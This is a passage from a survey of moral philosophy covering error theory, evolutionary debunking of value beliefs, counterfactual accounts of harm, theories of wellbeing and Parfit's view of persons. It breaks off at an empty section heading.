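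What passes this test depends on what we are like, and we might have been different. People seem to expect a genuine value to have a claim on us whether or not we happen to have the right dispositions. Lewis therefore conceded that Mackie is right if we speak strictly, because nothing meets that condition. On his view, if we speak loosely, the things we are disposed to value come close enough to deserve the name "value", though imperfectly. People have treated simultaneity in the same way. In relativity, two distant events that are simultaneous for one observer may not be for another, but hardly anyone concludes that distant events are never simultaneous. Lewis thought the choice between strict and loose speech was largely a matter of temperament. In a later paper, *Quasi Realism*, he remarked that a theory can deserve the name "moral realism" without the error that critics associate with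 it.

Joyce can reply that his translation test already allows for imperfect fit, because it can require a thing to satisfy most of the central beliefs about it rather than all of them. A lonely old woman with a cat and many enemies fits much of what people believed about witches, but she isn't an imperfect witch, because she lacks supernatural powers, and that feature matters more than all the others together. Joyce thinks the same is true of moral authority. He and Lewis could therefore agree about everything in the world and still disagree about how much moral authority matters.

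Lewis's proposal also depends on who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, warns that theories of this kind could become error theories if people's dispositions differ too much. If some people valued solitude and others company, however well they imagined both, neither would be something we are all disposed to value. One could restrict "we" to people with similar dispositions, but then two groups who disagreed about solitude would be making claims about different things.

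### What to do after accepting the error

If the error theorists are right, people must still decide what to do with the word "wrong", and they cannot settle this by asking what they morally ought to do. Ingram (2015), in *After Moral Error Theory, After Moral Realism*, explains that error theorists ask instead what would be in our interests. He discusses abolishing moral talk, keeping it as it is, and treating it as a useful fiction. Smith's part of the symposium suggests a further option, revising the concept.

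| Option | Would people say "stealing is wrong"? | Would they believe it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish moral talk | No | No | They need other ways to resist temptation and settle disputes |
| Keep it and believe it | Yes | Yes | They believe something they have good reason to think false |
| Keep it as a fiction | Yes | No, they make-believe | A pretence may be too weak to restrain anyone |
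| Substitute a corrected concept | Yes, in a new sense | Yes, in that sense | Listeners may hear the old sense |

Jonas Olson, a defender of the error theory, would keep moral talk and moral belief. Joyce would replace the belief with make-believe. A child who pretends that an upturned table is a ship thinks "this is a ship" without believing it, so she makes no mistake. Joyce thinks adults could treat "stealing is wrong" the same way. This would help them because people often give up a large later gain for a small immediate one. A shopkeeper may know that honesty will pay in the long run and still be tempted to cheat a customer today. If he tells himself that cheating is simply wrong, he is less likely to talk himself into it. But temptation also gives him a motive to remind himself that the wrongness is only make-believe, so the fiction may fail when he most needs it.

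Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner want to abolish moral talk. Ingram thinks their best argument is that moral talk makes conflicts harder to resolve. People who want different things can each give something up, but they may see no room for compromise if they think morality forbids them to give way. Ingram suggests that this is part of the reason for budget deadlocks in the US Congress, and that they would be easier to end if both sides considered only their interests. He admits that nobody knows how often moral talk has this effect. Interests can also block a compromise. A politician may gain votes from a deadlock, and a slave owner who considered only his own interests might see no reason to free anyone.

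Simon Blackburn, who defends a more sophisticated version of Ayer's view, doubts that abolishing moral judgement would change much. Someone who gave it up would still disapprove of murder and want murderers locked up. Blackburn calls this "shmoralising" and suspects that people were doing it all along. Ingram answers that shmoralisers would not claim that their judgements bind everyone. If Ingram is right, an abolitionist who shmoralised and then began to use the word "wrong" for what he disapproved of would come close to replacing the old concept with a corrected one.

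Smith describes this kind of substitution as an alternative to the error theory. If we found that no moral principle is a requirement of reason, he says, we could conclude that rightness "isn't everything we thought it was" and revise the concept. Physicists similarly kept the word "heat" but stopped using it to mean something that a hot body contains. If we revise "wrong" or "free will" in this way, listeners may keep drawing the old conclusions.

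Chemists could drop "phlogiston" easily because few people outside chemistry used the word and "oxygen" could replace it. As Ingram reports, Daniel Nolan, Greg Restall and Caroline West point out that moral terms are far more deeply embedded in ordinary thought. Three of the four options open to error theorists keep those terms in some form, so an error theorist can hold that nothing is morally wrong and still expect people to keep using the word "wrong".

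Ingram argues that the opposite combination is also possible. A moral realist, who thinks that some acts really are wrong, could still recommend that people stop saying or thinking so if moral talk does more harm than good. This wouldn't require them to believe anything false, just as most people get by without the technical vocabulary of chemistry and don't deny that molecules exist. But the realist's position is harder to defend than this comparison suggests, because she believes that moral facts make demands on people, and people who never think about those demands are less likely to meet them.

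Both kinds of abolitionist would have to keep some concept of wellbeing, since their case for giving up moral talk is that people would be better off without it.

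## Evolutionary debunking of value beliefs

Mackie and later error theorists tried to explain why people believe in binding moral requirements if there are none. Some philosophers have since used this kind of explanation to challenge the evidence for moral beliefs. They argue that if natural selection would have led us to believe cruelty is wrong whether or not it is, then our belief is no evidence that cruelty is wrong.

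Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of a *debunking argument*:

1. A person believes something because of a certain process. (Kahane calls this the causal premise.)
2. That process does not track the truth about the matter. (This is the epistemic premise.)
3. So her belief is unjustified.

If someone tossed a coin to decide whether her neighbour was honest, her belief would be unjustified even if it were true. But an influence unrelated to the truth undermines a belief only if nothing that tracks the truth also shaped it. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and that is no reason to doubt relativity, because he had good arguments for it.

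Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes an example from Richard Joyce. A man discovers that somebody once slipped him a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. He should now doubt his belief until he has checked it, even though Napoleon did lose. A debunking argument can therefore show that people lack a good reason for a belief, but not that the belief is false.

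### Whether moral facts explain moral beliefs

The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised a related doubt in 1977, without relying on evolution. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why she thought so, we need to mention the proton. Suppose a man turns a corner, sees some boys set fire to a cat, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. Harman argued that we can explain his thought by mentioning the burning cat and something about his upbringing and feelings, without supposing that the act really was wrong. He concluded that the man's reaction is not evidence of a moral fact in the way that the physicist's is evidence of a proton.

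Nicholas Sturgeon, a moral naturalist, answered by asking what would have happened if the moral facts had been different. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have done what he did, and we would not now think him depraved. Likewise, if what the boys did had not been wrong, they would have to have done something different, perhaps something that hurt nothing, and the man would not have condemned it. Sturgeon assumes some moral beliefs here, but he thought this was fair because the physicist also relies on a theory when she says there would have been no trail without a proton.

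His test is too easy to pass, though. A judge in 1600 could have said that if the accused had not been a witch, she would not have had the devil's mark on her arm, and he would not have believed she was a witch. According to his own theory, he would have been right. The physicist is in a better position because she can use her theory to predict the results of new experiments, including ones that could have contradicted it.

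Sinclair's reply doesn't depend on this test. We can explain Jo's belief that the water in the pipes has frozen by saying that the H2O in the pipes has frozen. We haven't mentioned water, but her belief is still justified, because water is H2O. If the wrongness of torture consists in something like causing unwanted agony, we have already mentioned what makes the act wrong when we mention only the agony. Harman's doubt is therefore much more serious for people who think moral properties are something over and above natural ones.

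### Joyce's argument

Joyce's evolutionary story begins with help between relatives. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, natural selection favours helping a relative if

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2 and for first cousins 1/8. An act that costs the helper one child is therefore favoured if it gives a brother more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight. Selection can also favour helping non-relatives who return the help, provided that people notice cheats and turn against them.

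Joyce thinks that a mere desire to help would not have kept this up, because people who are tired or tempted often want something else more. Someone who believes that she *must* help, whatever she wants, is more reliable. He concludes that natural selection gave people a tendency to believe in moral obligations. Selim Berker's lecture notes, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), reconstruct the rest of the argument:

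1. People evolved to make moral judgements because such judgements helped their ancestors to reproduce.
2. The judgements would have helped even if they had not been true.
3. So people would have evolved to make them even if they had not been true.
4. So people evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So moral judgements are unjustified.

Without premise 2 the argument would fail. People presumably also evolved to do simple arithmetic because it was useful, but it is hard to see how it could have been useful if they usually got it wrong. To support the step from 4 to 5, Joyce describes a paranoid man, John, who is convinced that Sally is out to get him, and would be whatever she did. Once we know this, his conviction gives us no reason to think she is.

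In *The Myth of Morality* Joyce went further and argued that moral judgements are probably false, because moral demands are unlikely to exist in any case. Berker points out that Joyce defends this extra premise with a version of Harman's argument. If Harman's argument is strong enough to support the premise, it can establish that moral judgements are probably false without any appeal to evolution.

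### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues instead against *realism* about value, by which she means the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Her argument applies to both what is good for a person and what is morally right.

Street starts from judgements that people make in nearly every society, such as that they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Many other judgements are possible but rare. For example, almost nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. She thinks natural selection influenced people's judgements indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies, like a chimpanzee's urge to protect its young, which then shaped what people came to judge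 once they had language. If people had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't theirs, they would probably have a different view of infanticide.

Realists then have to say how these evolutionary influences are related to the independent truths about value. If the two are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for most of our value judgements to be true. Street compares forming value judgements under such influences to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. She argues that realists can't rely on careful thought to correct for these influences, because we can only test value judgements against other value judgements, which have the same history.

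Realists can instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who recognised the truth about value. Street thinks this is a much worse scientific hypothesis than its rival, that certain judgements spread because of what they made people do. Parents who thought they should look after their children did look after them, and so left more descendants, which explains why the judgement spread without assuming that it was true. The rival hypothesis also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, a tendency that many of us now think mistaken. If it is mistaken, realists can't explain it by saying that our ancestors recognised that outsiders matter less.

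Naturalists might answer that natural selection could have made people good at noticing natural facts about, say, health and injury. Street replies that naturalists still have to know *which* natural facts are the good ones, and that they can find out only by consulting the value judgements under challenge.

### What each argument would take away

Street rejects realism about value but still holds that things can be good or bad. In her view, breaking a bone is bad because natural selection led us to regard it as bad and because this judgement holds up when we compare it with our other judgements. People can still be wrong about what is good for them if they would change their minds after such a comparison. She thinks Railton's account of a person's good escapes the dilemma because it makes that good depend on the person's own desires.

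Joyce's argument threatens only judgements that claim to bind people whatever they want. By itself it supports neither believing nor denying them, and in 2006 he wrote that we have "no grounds one way or another" for holding them. But *Moral Skepticism Part II* (2008) notes that Joyce himself still thought there were no moral facts, and he has since argued for this again in *Morality: From Error to Fiction*. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, finds all three of the book's arguments unpersuasive, including one that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs.

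Kahane describes a bleaker combination. If Joyce is right that claims to independent truth are part of what moral words mean, and the same is true of all value words, then a successful evolutionary argument would leave nobody with a justified belief that anything is good or bad, or that there is reason to do anything. The concept of harm might still apply to some things, but we could not justifiably say which.

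### The comparison with witchcraft

Nietzsche thought that people would stop believing in God once they understood how the belief had originated. Something like this happened with witchcraft. The Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías reported that there had been no witches in the villages until people began to talk and write about them. If rumour, fear and pressure to confess explained the confessions, the confessions were no longer evidence of witches.

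One way to undermine a moral judgement is to show that it rests on ignorance or false belief (Lillehammer 2003, *Debunking morality*). Accusations of witchcraft rested on false beliefs about why babies die and cattle sicken. People took such misfortunes as evidence of witchcraft, but illness and accident could explain them. The belief that a broken leg is bad for the person who has it doesn't seem to rest on any similar mistake. Even after we explain why people hold that belief, the leg is still broken and the person is still in pain.

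People had reasons to doubt that a curse could kill, apart from any explanation of why others believed it. Nobody has comparable evidence that pain is harmless, so anyone who wants to debunk the belief that pain is harmful has to rely on the evolutionary explanation of that belief alone.

### Replies on behalf of realism

David Enoch tries to escape Street's dilemma by explaining how value judgements could match the truth without either affecting the other. Two clocks can agree in this way if the same person set them both. Suppose that survival is usually good. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose value judgements helped them survive, so people now tend to judge that what promotes survival is good, and they tend to be right even though they didn't need to detect the truth about value.

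The obvious objection is that Enoch has assumed a value judgement of the kind that Street questions. Darwin remarked that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among them could assume that the success of the hive is good and explain in the same way why their judgements are reliable. Enoch can answer that he wants to explain how realism and evolution could both be true, and does not need to convince somebody who doubts every value judgement. He succeeds in that, but he does not show whether we are any better placed than these imagined people. A 2023 paper, *Reason monolithism*, similarly argues that T. M. Scanlon's realism, which also does not rely on tracking, escapes the dilemma as Street stated it but runs into another version.

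Katia Vavova asks what the debunker allows us to assume. If we may assume nothing about what is good, we can't tell whether natural selection led us astray, because for all we know having many descendants is the only thing that matters. Shafer-Landau, in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, mentions beliefs people form when very drunk. We know that drink distorts judgement because we can compare what drunk people think with how things are. To make a similar comparison for value, we would already have to know something about value. But if we may assume, for example, that pain is bad and that children's lives matter, natural selection seems to have led us to many true beliefs.

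The debunker might reply that she doesn't have to show that we are mistaken, only that we can't prove our reliability without using value judgements. Vavova thinks that requiring this kind of proof would undermine all our beliefs, because nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them.

This is a serious problem for the debunker, but perception still has an advantage over value judgement. We can use what we see and touch to explain why our ancestors needed accurate senses, because those who failed to notice a fire or a predator died. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* describes this contrast as a common reason for thinking that debunking threatens ethics but not perception. A realist who starts from her own value judgements can offer Enoch's explanation, but independent truths about value can't injure or kill people who fail to notice them.

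Mathematics is a harder case for debunkers. Joyce imagines an ancestor who flees from three lions, sees two give up, and slows down. A third lion is still behind him, so Joyce argues that believing one and one make two would help him only because it is true. Justin Clarke-Doane objects that what matters to the man is whether there is another lion, which we can state without mentioning numbers. If so, natural selection did not require truths about numbers any more than it required truths about value, and a debunker of ethics may have to doubt arithmetic as well.

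Berker's notes *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describe a common complaint that Street's argument would make what we have reason to *believe* depend on our attitudes too, which many people find absurd. Street thinks her dilemma extends that far, but leaves the subject for another occasion. She can accept the result, but then the evidence for evolution is good evidence only relative to attitudes we happen to have.

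### The evidence about evolution

Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and says that her conclusions hold only if those claims are roughly right. In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) says recent work suggests that the moral sense evolved chiefly to promote cooperation in small groups. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Curry and two colleagues reported that, in records of 60 societies, people treated seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives and returning favours, as morally good in 961 of 962 cases. This doesn't show that the cause is genetic, because a society that condemned people for returning favours would probably not last long, whatever genes its members had.

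Experiments with infants, who have had less time to learn from others, ought to be more informative. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a puppet-like shape that struggled up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it down. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds then reached for the helper. A replication by 37 laboratories, published in 2024, had usable results from 567 infants, and only 49 per cent of them chose the helper. This undermines some of the most quoted evidence that part of morality is innate, though it does not prove that none of it is.

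*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses of Street and Joyce. Sinclair argues that even if the hypotheses are true, they leave a gap in explaining people's moral judgements. Joyce's hypothesis would explain why people are able to make moral judgements but not why they condemn slavery, just as the ability to learn a language doesn't explain why someone speaks Finnish. Street's hypothesis would explain tendencies towards some judgements but not others.

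Kahane thinks debunkers can answer some of these doubts. If a moral tendency spread by chance instead of by selection, it would be even more like the result of a coin toss. But he also thinks people's values vary too much for evolution to explain them all in a straightforward way. He suggests that if we can tell roughly which judgements evolution influenced most, we should trust those less and need not give up the rest.

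### Pain, kin and purity

Some moral beliefs look very vulnerable to evolutionary debunking. In 2003 Debra Lieberman and colleagues reported that the longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, the more strongly they condemned incest between other siblings. This held even when the researchers controlled for how closely related the people were to the siblings they had lived with. How long a woman lived with her brother has no bearing on whether two other siblings did wrong. She may have other grounds for condemning them, such as the danger of abuse, but she should not rely on the strength of her feeling. The same goes for judgements of purity that come from disgust. Disgust probably evolved because it protected people from disease, yet many people also condemn a family for cooking and eating its own dead dog when the meat is safe.

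Kahane considers the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad to be among the most obvious candidates for debunking. An animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. In *Evolution and impartiality* (2014), he uses this point against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who appeal to evolution to discredit special concern for oneself and one's family but keep the principle that everyone's good matters equally. If their argument succeeds, he says, they must also give up the belief that suffering is bad.

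Whether he is right depends on what "bad" means here. Street asks whether a sensation could be a pain even if the person feeling it didn't mind it. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. If another drug made a man enjoy the sensation from his broken leg, he would still have reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself would still be bad for him. If instead nothing counts as pain unless the person minds it, then its badness depends at least partly on the person minding it. Street concludes that pain doesn't support realism in either case.

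Some realists, such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, can hold that pain is bad whatever the sufferer *believes* about it, while agreeing that it would not be pain if she didn't dislike it.

On either view, the belief "this migraine is bad for her" is less exposed to debunking than a judgement about incest or dead dogs. Natural selection explains why she dislikes the sensation, and her dislike is part of what makes the belief true. If a drug stopped her minding the sensation, she would rightly stop thinking it bad. Only the belief that the sensation would be bad however anyone felt about it is as exposed as those other judgements.

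Saying that her migraine gives a stranger a reason to help is a further step. Hamilton's rule predicts concern for relatives, and Singer hopes that reasoning can extend this concern to everybody. Kahane compares him to someone who tells a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass in his own garden that, to be consistent, he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. The comparison assumes that concern for relatives is equally pointless. But if a migraine is bad for the person who has it, her brother's concern is at least a response to something bad, and a stranger's migraine is bad for the stranger in the same way.

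## Harm and wellbeing under analysis

A migraine is bad for the woman who has it, whatever brought it on. Saying that something *harmed* her adds the claim that some event made her life go worse. Philosophers have struggled to say what her life must be worse than, and at least one has proposed giving up the concept of harm.

### Worse than it would have been

The answer that Erik Carlson calls probably the most widely held is the *counterfactual comparative account*. An event harms you if your life goes worse, on the whole, than it would have gone without that event. The size of the harm is

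(wellbeing you would have had) − (wellbeing you have).

If a driver hits a cyclist whose wellbeing is now 40 but would have been 60 without the accident, the accident has harmed her by the difference, 20. If the difference is negative, the event benefited her. Nobody can measure wellbeing this exactly, but invented numbers make it easier to see what the account implies. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) decides what would have happened by looking at the closest possible world without the event, meaning the way things could have gone that is otherwise most like what actually happened.

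The counterfactual account gives the right results in cases where the simpler method of comparing people with how they were before does not. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. Suppose his wellbeing was 30 before the drug and stays at 30, but would otherwise have risen to 70. He is no worse off than before, yet the drug has plainly harmed him, and the counterfactual account puts the harm at 40. The account also explains how a painless killing harms its victim, who loses the years he would have had.

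The counterfactual account of harm, which compares a person's wellbeing after an event with what it would have been otherwise, gives implausible results when another attacker is waiting. Suppose a mugger breaks a man's arm, which lowers his wellbeing from 60 to 40, and a rival round the corner would otherwise have done exactly the same. Without the attack the man would still be at 40, so the harm is 40 − 40 = 0. The rival never touched him, so on this account neither mugger harmed him, even though his arm is broken. In an example from Johansson and Risberg, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. If one eye leaves Batman at 50 and both would have left him at 40, the account implies that the Joker benefited him by 10.

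The account implies that failing to give someone a gift can harm them, even when there seems to be no harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. If Robin's wellbeing is 60 and would have been 62 with the clubs, then on this account Batman has harmed him by 2.

The account can also wrongly classify a sign of harm as a harm. Johansson and Risberg imagine an all-knowing being who believes that Robin is in pain. If the being had not formed this belief, that would have been because Robin was not in pain. On this account, the belief therefore harms him.

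### Bradley's case for giving up "harm"

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Johansson and Risberg quote his remark that harm deserves to "go the way of phlogiston". Bradley thought the rival accounts of harm did no better. For example, if harming someone means causing her to be in a bad state, a painless killing may be harmless, because being dead is not painful or unpleasant. He also thought people are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it wrong, which muddles their judgements about harm.

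Comparing harm to phlogiston is misleading. Chemists deny that anything contains phlogiston, but Bradley does not deny that bad things happen to people who get mugged, or that we have reason to avoid injuring their arms. He thinks we should state such reasons without the word "harm", for instance by saying that the man's wellbeing is at 40 and would be at 60 if nobody had attacked him. This proposal is closer to Taylor and Vickers's advice about words with too many uses than to what chemists did with phlogiston, and Bradley intends it for philosophers, not parents or nurses.

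A replacement for the concept of harm might also bring back the question Bradley hoped to avoid. John Stuart Mill held that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. If we rewrote his principle to mention "making others worse off than they would have been", the mugger could plead that his rival would have robbed the victim anyway. We would then have to say which comparison counts.

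### Repairs

Hanna keeps the counterfactual account and accepts many of its odd verdicts. An event can harm someone in one respect without being bad for her on balance. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. Hanna also borrows from Neil Feit the idea that several events can harm someone together. If neither mugger had been there, the man would be at 60, so together they have left him 20 lower, even though removing only one would have made no difference.

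Hanna thinks Batman did harm Robin a little by keeping the golf clubs. The Joker affects Robin only by changing Batman's mind, so if the Joker's persuasion harmed Robin, Batman's change of mind did too. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, tries to avoid this verdict by arguing that somebody who decides to keep a present would often have kept it anyway, so his change of mind makes no difference. Hanna replies that this doesn't cover a man who fully meant to give the present until somebody persuaded him that his friend wouldn't like it.

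Hanna revises the account for one kind of case. Knight, in a fury, chokes a philosopher called Phil, whom he would have dismembered if he had not been taking anger management classes. If Phil's wellbeing is at 40 and would otherwise have been at 5, the original account implies that the choking benefited him by 35. Hanna thinks this is wrong if Knight acted freely, because Knight could have refrained from hurting Phil. Hanna would instead compare Phil's 40 with the 60 he would have had if Knight had not tried to hurt him, which makes the choking a harm of 20. But Hanna says the original verdict was right if free agents could not have acted otherwise. A discovery about free will could then show that the choking benefited Phil, and it is hard to believe that Phil cannot know whether Knight harmed him without such a discovery.

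Daniel Immerman avoids the issue of free will by asking how Phil would have fared if Knight had done nothing to him. Risberg and Johansson (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this test fails when someone does several things at once. Suppose a man stamps on a stranger's foot while handing her a winning lottery ticket. She would have been worse off if he had done nothing to her, so according to the test, the stamping did not harm her.

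Alastair Norcross is more sceptical. He thinks the right comparison depends on the conversation, so there is no fundamental fact about whether an act harmed someone. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) defends the standard account against him. Johansson and Risberg point out that a mosquito bite is still harmful in a conversation about fatal accidents, whereas we may stop calling someone "tall" when basketball players come into the room.

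On their own analysis, an event harms someone if it adversely affects her wellbeing. They leave "adversely affects" undefined because people already understand it from other subjects. A stock market crash can damage an economy even if another crash would otherwise have come, and an expert's belief that the economy is in trouble does not damage it. By the same standard, the mugger harmed the man, and the all-knowing being did not harm Robin. They answer the objection that "adversely affects" is only another way of saying "harms" by pointing out that a bad revision can adversely affect a poem, though nobody can harm a poem. They also argue that taking many forms does not make harm a jumble. The word "murder" is useful because it covers both poisoning people and pushing them out of aeroplanes.

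They concede that their analysis is less informative than its rivals. This need not count against the concept, since people got by for thousands of years without a definition of water. But the analysis doesn't help with the drug that removes a widow's grief, because we would first have to know whether grief is part of a good life.

### What the numbers are supposed to measure

Philosophers have three main theories of wellbeing. Hedonists think it consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) defines the simplest form of the desire-fulfilment theory as the view that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. Railton's account of a person's good is related to this theory. Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people apart from any pleasure they give or desire they satisfy. The list in Hooker's *The Elements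 of Well-Being* contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but leaves out living a morally good life.

Theorists of wellbeing disagree about whether slander harms a woman who never hears it. If it has no effect on how she feels, a hedonist will say it did not harm her. A desire theorist will say it did if she wanted a good reputation, and an objective-list theorist may ask whether she lost a friend because of it.

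Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, doubts that researchers need to choose one of these theories for every purpose. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017) she argues that different sciences legitimately use different concepts of wellbeing. Psychologists may ask adults how satisfied they are with their lives, while medical researchers ask whether patients can wash and dress themselves. Neither question suits a toddler. She and Ramesh Raghavan proposed that a young child does well if he develops the abilities he will need later and also engages with the world as children do, with curiosity and spontaneity.

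The choice of concept can change the answer to a practical question. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' ratings of their lives rose with income all the way up the scale, but that their daily feelings stopped improving at about 75,000 dollars a year. A reanalysis that Kahneman published with two colleagues in 2023 found that happiness kept rising for most people, so the two measures diverge less than he had thought. A policy could still improve one at the expense of the other.

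Alexandrova also argues that claims about wellbeing are often *mixed*, meaning that they are empirical but one of their terms presupposes a value judgement. To test whether long commutes lower wellbeing, a researcher has to decide what counts as doing well, which survey data cannot settle. Alexandrova thinks such claims can still be objective if researchers state their value judgements openly and let the people affected challenge them. A researcher could avoid the issue by reporting only "life satisfaction scores", but this would not show commuters whether they would be better off moving house.

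Researchers on wellbeing have no agreed theory against which to check these measures. This makes it harder to defend the view that they all measure one thing, as mercury and gas thermometers both measure temperature. Physicists could check those thermometers against one another and against a theory of temperature.

### Whether "good for" adds anything

Thomas Hurka thinks philosophers could do without a special concept of wellbeing. In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'* (2020), he compares two arguments for promoting pleasure. One philosopher says that we ought to promote what is *simply good*, that only what is good *for* individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. Another says that we ought to promote what is simply good and that only pleasure is. Both give the same advice for the same reason, so Hurka asks what the concept of "good for"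 adds.

Defenders of "good for" say that it expresses a relation to a person. If they mean that a thing is good for her *because* of some relation, such as her enjoying it, Hurka answers that a thing can be simply good for that reason too. If they mean that the value itself is "for her", he thinks nobody has explained what this means. He does not object to using "good for her" to mean "simply good and part of her life". In that sense the cyclist's life still contains 40 units of good instead of 60, so the harm can still be calculated.

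Richard Kraut holds the opposite view. Hurka reports that Kraut compares "simply good" to phlogiston, arguing that it adds nothing useful to what we can say with "good for". Kraut describes a mathematician who teaches her son mathematics only to add to the world's mathematical knowledge, and calls her motive "chilly". Hurka answers that he can criticise her too, because her son's enjoyment is simply good and she ignores it.

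A better reply to Hurka uses the example of punishment. Suppose it is simply good that a murderer suffers in prison. His suffering is part of his life, but hardly anyone would say it is good *for him*. Hurka can add a condition, for instance that the murderer must want or enjoy the suffering. But to choose the right condition, we have to ask what makes a life go well for the person living it, which is what hedonists and desire theorists were arguing about. Hooker also defends the concept of wellbeing against the charge that it is unimportant because we could cover everything that matters by mentioning pleasure, friendship and so on separately.

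### Parfit's account of persons

Harm and wellbeing both seem to require somebody whose life goes well or badly. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that most people are mistaken about what a person is. They tend to think that a person is something separate from a brain, body and experiences, and that any future person must either be that same person or not. Parfit held that a person's existence consists only in a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He compared a person to a nation such as France, which exists but is nothing more than its citizens, their territory and how they live together.

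This lets us see how a new ontology might affect concern for one's own wellbeing. Parfit's main example is an imaginary operation. He is one of identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, as are his brothers' brains, and surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Both patients wake up with his character, seem to remember his life and believe that they are him.

People have survived with much of one half of the brain destroyed, so Parfit would presumably survive if only one transplant worked. It would be strange if he died because both worked. But he can't be one of the patients rather than the other, since each has an equal claim, and he can't be both, since they are two people who may lead separate lives. Parfit concluded that the best description is that he is neither. He also concluded that this doesn't matter much, because his relation to each patient contains everything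 worth caring about in ordinary survival. What matters is that memories, intentions and character continue, and identity usually accompanies them.

Parfit thought this might weaken our reasons for special concern about our own future. On an *extreme* view we would have no such reasons, while on a *moderate* view the psychological connections would provide them, though they could be weaker when there are fewer connections. He thought both views were defensible. His example was a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Because the boy is only weakly connected to that old man, Parfit suggested that we might criticise his imprudence much as we criticise harming someone else. He also thought it might matter less how we divide burdens between people if the boundaries between lives are less deep. He wrote that he himself became less concerned about the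 rest of his own life and more concerned about other people.

The counterfactual account of harm would need changing too. Suppose surgeons divide a healthy man, who would otherwise have had forty good years, into two people. If he is neither of them, his life has ended, and the account treats this as harming him as much as killing him would. But if Parfit is right, he has lost nothing that matters. We could fix the definition by counting the wellbeing of anyone suitably connected to him, but we would then have to decide whether two good lives are twice the benefit of one.

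Mark Johnston objected to Parfit in 1997 that people never based their concern for themselves on a theory of what persons are, so a better theory gives them no reason to give up that concern. *Death and the Self* (2018), by Shaun Nichols and colleagues, provides some evidence for his view. It reported that Tibetan Buddhist monks denied more firmly than other groups that the self continues, yet were more afraid of death and less willing to give up some of their own life to extend a stranger's. This suggests that concern for one's own future can survive a change in beliefs about what the self is, though it doesn't refute Parfit, who was asking what we have reason to care about.

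### Concepts that people live by

Some philosophers think there is a limit to how far any new ontology could go. McAllister (2026) argues in *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences* that physicists can replace their whole picture of a thing because they can identify the thing without that picture. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted showed that an electric current turns a compass needle. Physicists could produce this effect whenever they liked, so they kept track of it for decades while theories about its cause changed.

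McAllister thinks that identifying a marriage or a purification ritual requires knowing what the participants take themselves to be doing. An anthropologist who records only that people washed and exchanged objects has not yet identified a ritual. A theory that left out all such meanings would therefore lose the thing it was meant to explain. McAllister points to behaviourism, which studied only stimuli and responses, and which psychologists eventually abandoned in favour of talk about beliefs and intentions. Neuroscientists who study religious experience also have to ask people which of their experiences were religious. If he is right, nobody could replace fairness as Lavoisier replaced phlogiston, because identifying cases of fairness requires understanding norms and reasons.

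McAllister's argument covers only part of the concept of harm. We need to understand meanings to recognise a humiliation, but a doctor can find a broken leg on an X-ray. He also counts any successful move to non-interpretive categories as a change of subject, so it is hard to see what could refute him.

Witchcraft is a more serious problem for McAllister's argument. A historian of the witch trials has to understand what the villagers meant by "witch" to identify an accusation of witchcraft, but she doesn't believe that anyone was one. An error theorist could study fairness in the same way, recording what people consider unfair while denying that anything is. McAllister could answer that he was defending the practices as objects of study, and those do remain. But then his argument shows only that we can still study people's judgements about fairness, not whether any of them are true.

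### The five criteria

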